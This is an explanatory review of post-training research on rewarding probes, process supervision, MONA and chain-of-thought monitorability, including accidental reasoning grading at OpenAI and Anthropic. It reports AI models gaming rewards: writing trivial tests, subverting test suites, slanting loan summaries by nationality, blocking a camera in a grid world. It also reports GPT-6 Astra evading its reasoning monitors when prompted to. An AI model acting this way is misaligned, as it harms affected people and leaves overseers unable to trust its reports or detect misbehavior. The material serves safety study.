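- **Formatting.** Reward shaping and removing tokens were the best ways to reduce bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. But targeting one of these usually reduced the others too. Autoencoder features were more selective, though they had a weaker effect on the target.
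- **Safety.** Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.
- **Behavior on particular prompts.** The researchers tried to reduce four behaviors, including the flattery about physics and the invented links. The best remedy reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links.

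The physics result shows why a correctly identified concept can still be hard to remove. The model already flattered users before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples of flattery outside physics. Increasing λ reduced flattery to about its level before DPO but no lower, and very large values damaged the model's general performance.

Subtracting a score works best when the concepts are independent. If a "flattery" score also rises with ordinary politeness, subtracting it penalizes both. A concept bottleneck has the same problem when one concept's score also encodes information about another.

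### Using a probe as both reward and monitor

Developers also use probes to monitor models after training. A monitor is more trustworthy if training has not rewarded the model for passing it. The main objection to methods like RLFR is that the model could learn to pass the probe instead of telling the truth, which would leave the developer with a misleading reward and a broken monitor. Rewarding a model's written reasoning raises similar concerns.

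A policy could get an undeserved score from a probe in two ways. It could change its internal activity so that the probe scores a false claim as true, or it could write text that misleads a probe on another model. In RLFR, the reward probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so changing the policy's own activity doesn't directly increase the reward. Misleading text still could. The checks for readable and specific writing limit this but don't rule it out.

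Prasad and colleagues reply that, in their experiment, learning the desired behavior was easier for the policy than evading the probes. They accept that further training could change this.

Their results support the reply for a training run of this length. When no corrections were left in the text, the probes that flag false claims caught about 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained policy's. The reward probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the policy's activity or the frozen copy's. But the flagging probes never supplied the reward, so the first result doesn't show that a monitor would stay accurate if a model were trained against that monitor's score.

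*Anatomy of Post-Training* shows that training can weaken an internal pattern that developers want to use later. In one experiment, the researchers tried to strengthen refusals by steering, which means adding a pattern associated with refusal to the model's internal activity during training. Afterwards, adding that pattern had less effect on how often the model refused, and recalculating it from the trained model restored only part of the effect. This doesn't refute the reply, because steering changes a model's activity directly, while RLFR only reads a frozen copy.

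Keeping separate probes for monitoring, as RLFR does, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because two probes may depend on the same internal patterns. After training, developers would still need to compare the monitor's outputs with the results of newly checked claims, preferably using a different grader from the one that supplied the monitor's labels.

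## Deciding whether to reward a model's private reasoning

A probe may become less reliable as a monitor if it also supplies a reward, and the same concern applies to a model's chain of thought. Developers read the chain of thought to check whether a model is cheating, and this works less well if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good. But there is also a safety argument for process supervision, since rewarding only results creates an incentive to fake them.

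### Ought's argument against rewarding outcomes

The research organization Ought argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process instead of outcomes, partly because a capable system will eventually game any measure of its results. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would object to if we understood them", so developers reward results that seem good. Training will then favor tampering with a sensor if that is easier than doing the job well.

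The other reason was that many important tasks have no timely outcome. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades can't be checked soon enough to train the model that made it. People already rely on process in such cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

Ought wanted to build AI systems the same way, by dividing long tasks into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that have a high risk of bias or aren't randomized trials, and summarize the rest.

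Many of the step labels in use today, such as Math-Shepherd's, don't meet this standard because they still depend on outcomes.

Ought also saw why developers might not follow its advice. Training a whole system on one measure of success nearly always improves that measure, and this approach had already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

### Byrnes's objections

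*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, by Byrnes, examines Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision. The AI thinks in isolation, perhaps for five hours, and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Auditors judge a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, but nobody has to read the thinking behind them. Training uses only these judgments, and each judgment adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

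Byrnes at first thought the name "process-based" was "almost a shell game", because each proposal is itself the outcome of a hidden process. He later agreed that the method solves a narrower problem. An AI that gains influence by harmful means gets no reward for the results, so training doesn't reinforce the habit.

He still has two objections. The first is that the AI may develop long-term goals anyway. Predicting what will happen helps it predict what auditors will approve, so an AI that pursues certain consequences could earn approval throughout training and then cause harm in a new situation, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

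Byrnes feels more strongly about the second objection, the loss of capability. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the best next step, but an auditor would need to know the design almost as well as the AI does to pick it out of thousands of similar proposals. The auditor also can't confirm that the AI doesn't already know the answer. Byrnes doubts that an AI trained this way could do anything significant. However, he assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

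### Rewarding actions before their results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a closely related method on language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of crediting an action with later rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, MONA uses an overseer's judgment:

credit for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

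The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be, and must not depend on the action's results. A model can still learn long plans this way, but only if the overseer can see why each action helps.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one after reading only its summary. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. A frozen copy of the model checked each summary and could deduct up to 1 point for any hint of the applicant's nationality.

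The researchers built the data so that discriminating by nationality would increase a model's reward. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

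Consider a Welsh applicant whose expenses exceed her income. A neutral summary will probably lead to a rejection and a favorable one to an acceptance:

| Summary | Monitor's penalty | Decision | Decision reward | Summary's credit, ordinary training | Summary's credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | Reject | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Favorable | 0 | Accept | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Ordinary training rewards the favorable summary, although the monitor detects no problem with either. Under MONA, the decision's reward applies only to the second step, so it doesn't encourage the model to slant the summary.

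With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but emphasized how little money she had left when she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationalities in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference.

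A mistake during the research suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to hide its discrimination. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards for later results can produce hidden signals than that penalties do.

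The source of the approval also matters. When a separate frozen model made the decision and the researchers rewarded the summary according to the result, the slanted summaries returned. Math-Shepherd's labels and rewards for progress toward a right answer also depend on outcomes, so they can't serve as MONA's approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails.

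### The cost of MONA

In the loan experiment, MONA lowered the reward by as much as 0.6 points per application, but all of the lost reward came from discrimination. A programming experiment had a similar result. The model wrote ten tests, which a judge checked for correctness but not for variety, and then wrote code that had to pass them. For a sorting problem, the model trained the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward in training but did better on hidden tests.

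MONA sacrifices more performance when the outcome is a trustworthy measure. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would be very unlikely to have approved that move in advance, so a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, and don't recommend it for current ones.

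Developers can also compromise by counting rewards for only a limited number of later steps. In a small grid world where the agent could cheat by blocking a camera, counting more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more likely.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The evidence is also limited to two-step tasks with one language model and a toy environment.

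### Why developers leave private reasoning unrewarded

Neither Karnofsky's version nor MONA requires rewarding private reasoning, because an overseer can judge the proposed action instead. The two safety arguments conflict when the supervised process is the chain of thought itself.

The case for leaving a model's private reasoning out of the reward depends on monitorability, how well an observer can detect the model's misbehavior by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this on an agent that had to make all the tests in a code repository pass. During training, the agent found two ways to subvert the tests that worked in nearly all of its environments. A monitor that read the agent's chain of thought, actions and final outputs was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

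The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explains in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring can work because standard models can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A model that needs complex reasoning to do harm is therefore likely to leave evidence. But monitoring will miss harms that take little reasoning, and very advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions.

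Penalizing bad reasoning can lead a model to hide it instead of changing its behavior. The Forum therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also doesn't recommend publishing chains of thought, because public scrutiny could push companies to sanitize them.

### Visible steps, private reasoning and chosen examples

A developer can follow the Forum's advice and still reward the solution steps that the user sees. In the pen problem, a model might privately guess the number of packs and then present a neat division. If the grader reads only the presented solution, training doesn't directly reward the model for removing the guess from its private reasoning. However, rewarding the visible text sometimes changes the private reasoning too.

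Rewarding private reasoning means that a grader reads it and the grader's verdict affects the reward. When a model is trained on final answers alone, the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning is written.

In much of the research on step rewards in mathematics, this distinction doesn't apply because the model writes a single text that serves as both reasoning and solution. The risk is probably small in that setting, because a model that gets arithmetic wrong usually has no bad intentions to hide. The risk is greater for an agent that can tamper with its tests and might mention a plan to do so in its reasoning.

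Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used on its o-series reasoning models, shapes private reasoning mainly through examples. A model receives a request along with written safety rules, reasons about the rules and answers. A judge model that also has the rules helps select good examples, and fine-tuning on them teaches the model to reason and answer similarly without the rules in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge scores the answer without seeing the chain of thought, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning.

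A model trained to copy selected examples has less opportunity to discover what fools a judge than one trained through thousands of rounds of trial and reward. But copying may still teach the model that its reasoning should look responsible, which could make it less likely to write down a bad intention.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule against training on chains of thought. It built a system to detect such training, ran it on past runs and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that OpenAI consulted before publishing its findings, names two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026). The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking.

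OpenAI looked for damage in two main ways. It compared graders that could read the chain of thought with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

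Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the news had raised. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect. Suppose the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the 1.5% of attempts that were affected, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That would be 15 in every million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research suggests is possible, those attempts would contain about 150 million of them. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its monitorability score stayed the same.

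The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. Redwood Research thinks that even graders whose instructions differ only slightly might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% difference caused by access to the reasoning. It estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying content.

OpenAI also cited experiments in which more grading did not change several properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounded. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but noted that grading might still change rare admissions of bad goals. It added that OpenAI's evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

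### Accidental grading at Anthropic

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* (2026), a technical error let the reward depend on the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because the company's priorities were unclear.

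Redwood Research called Anthropic's processes inadequate. It thought that inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have revealed the error that affected 8% of episodes. A fair sample of that size would have a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode. For the earlier error, the chance would be at most about 1%. A better test for rare errors is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. Software could run this test on a very large number of episodes.

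Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It thinks Anthropic's models don't clearly separate private reasoning from visible output, so rewards for the output also affect the reasoning. It also acknowledges that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on monitorability in its safety case for Mythos.

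The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI disclosed the error later, so even a well-informed outsider couldn't tell that it had occurred.

### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

Monitorability can also fall without a known grading error. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, 2026). OpenAI meant that the reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack reported that Astra was also significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most response lengths.

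OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and with incentives to evade its chain-of-thought monitors. In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade the monitors when given these incentives, which were mostly direct instructions to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid secret reasoning inside ordinary text, and suggested that evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. A model can therefore behave better on average while its remaining violations become harder to detect.

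Astra's architecture adds another concern. Fortune (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, says that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The experts didn't necessarily blame this design for Astra's lower monitorability, but they feared that other companies would take it further, until people could no longer read how a model reasons. A rule against grading chains of thought would not prevent this, because there might be little written reasoning left to protect.

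### When rewarding private reasoning might be justified

The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception to its own advice. It accepts that process supervision may improve safety but require training the chain of thought, and that future research may show this is the right choice even if it makes the model harder to monitor. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much safer the supervised model is and how much the developer relies on reading its reasoning.

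Redwood Research gives a different reason not to treat the rule as absolute. Models often learn from the outputs of earlier models and may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. This inheritance, or the effect of rewarding visible text, could do more damage than accidentally grading a small amount of private reasoning. Companies that focus on preventing such accidents could therefore overlook a larger problem.

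A developer could also reward reasoning for being informative instead of well-behaved. For example, a monitor might read the chain of thought and predict whether the model cheated on a test, and the model would get a reward if the prediction was right. Admitting to cheating would then get as much of this reward as accurately describing an honest solution. To check the predictions, the developer would need another way to find out which attempts involved cheating, so the method could directly reward honesty only about cheating the developer can already detect. The method would be most valuable if the model were equally open about cheating the developer can't detect, but training could not guarantee this.

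MONA could reduce one of the risks by limiting the influence of later results. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers who use a monitor-like reward to avoid ordinary training over many steps unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning. But MONA offers little protection if a model writes its chain of thought and its answer in the same step, because a single reward then covers both and the model can still be rewarded for reasoning that misleads the grader.
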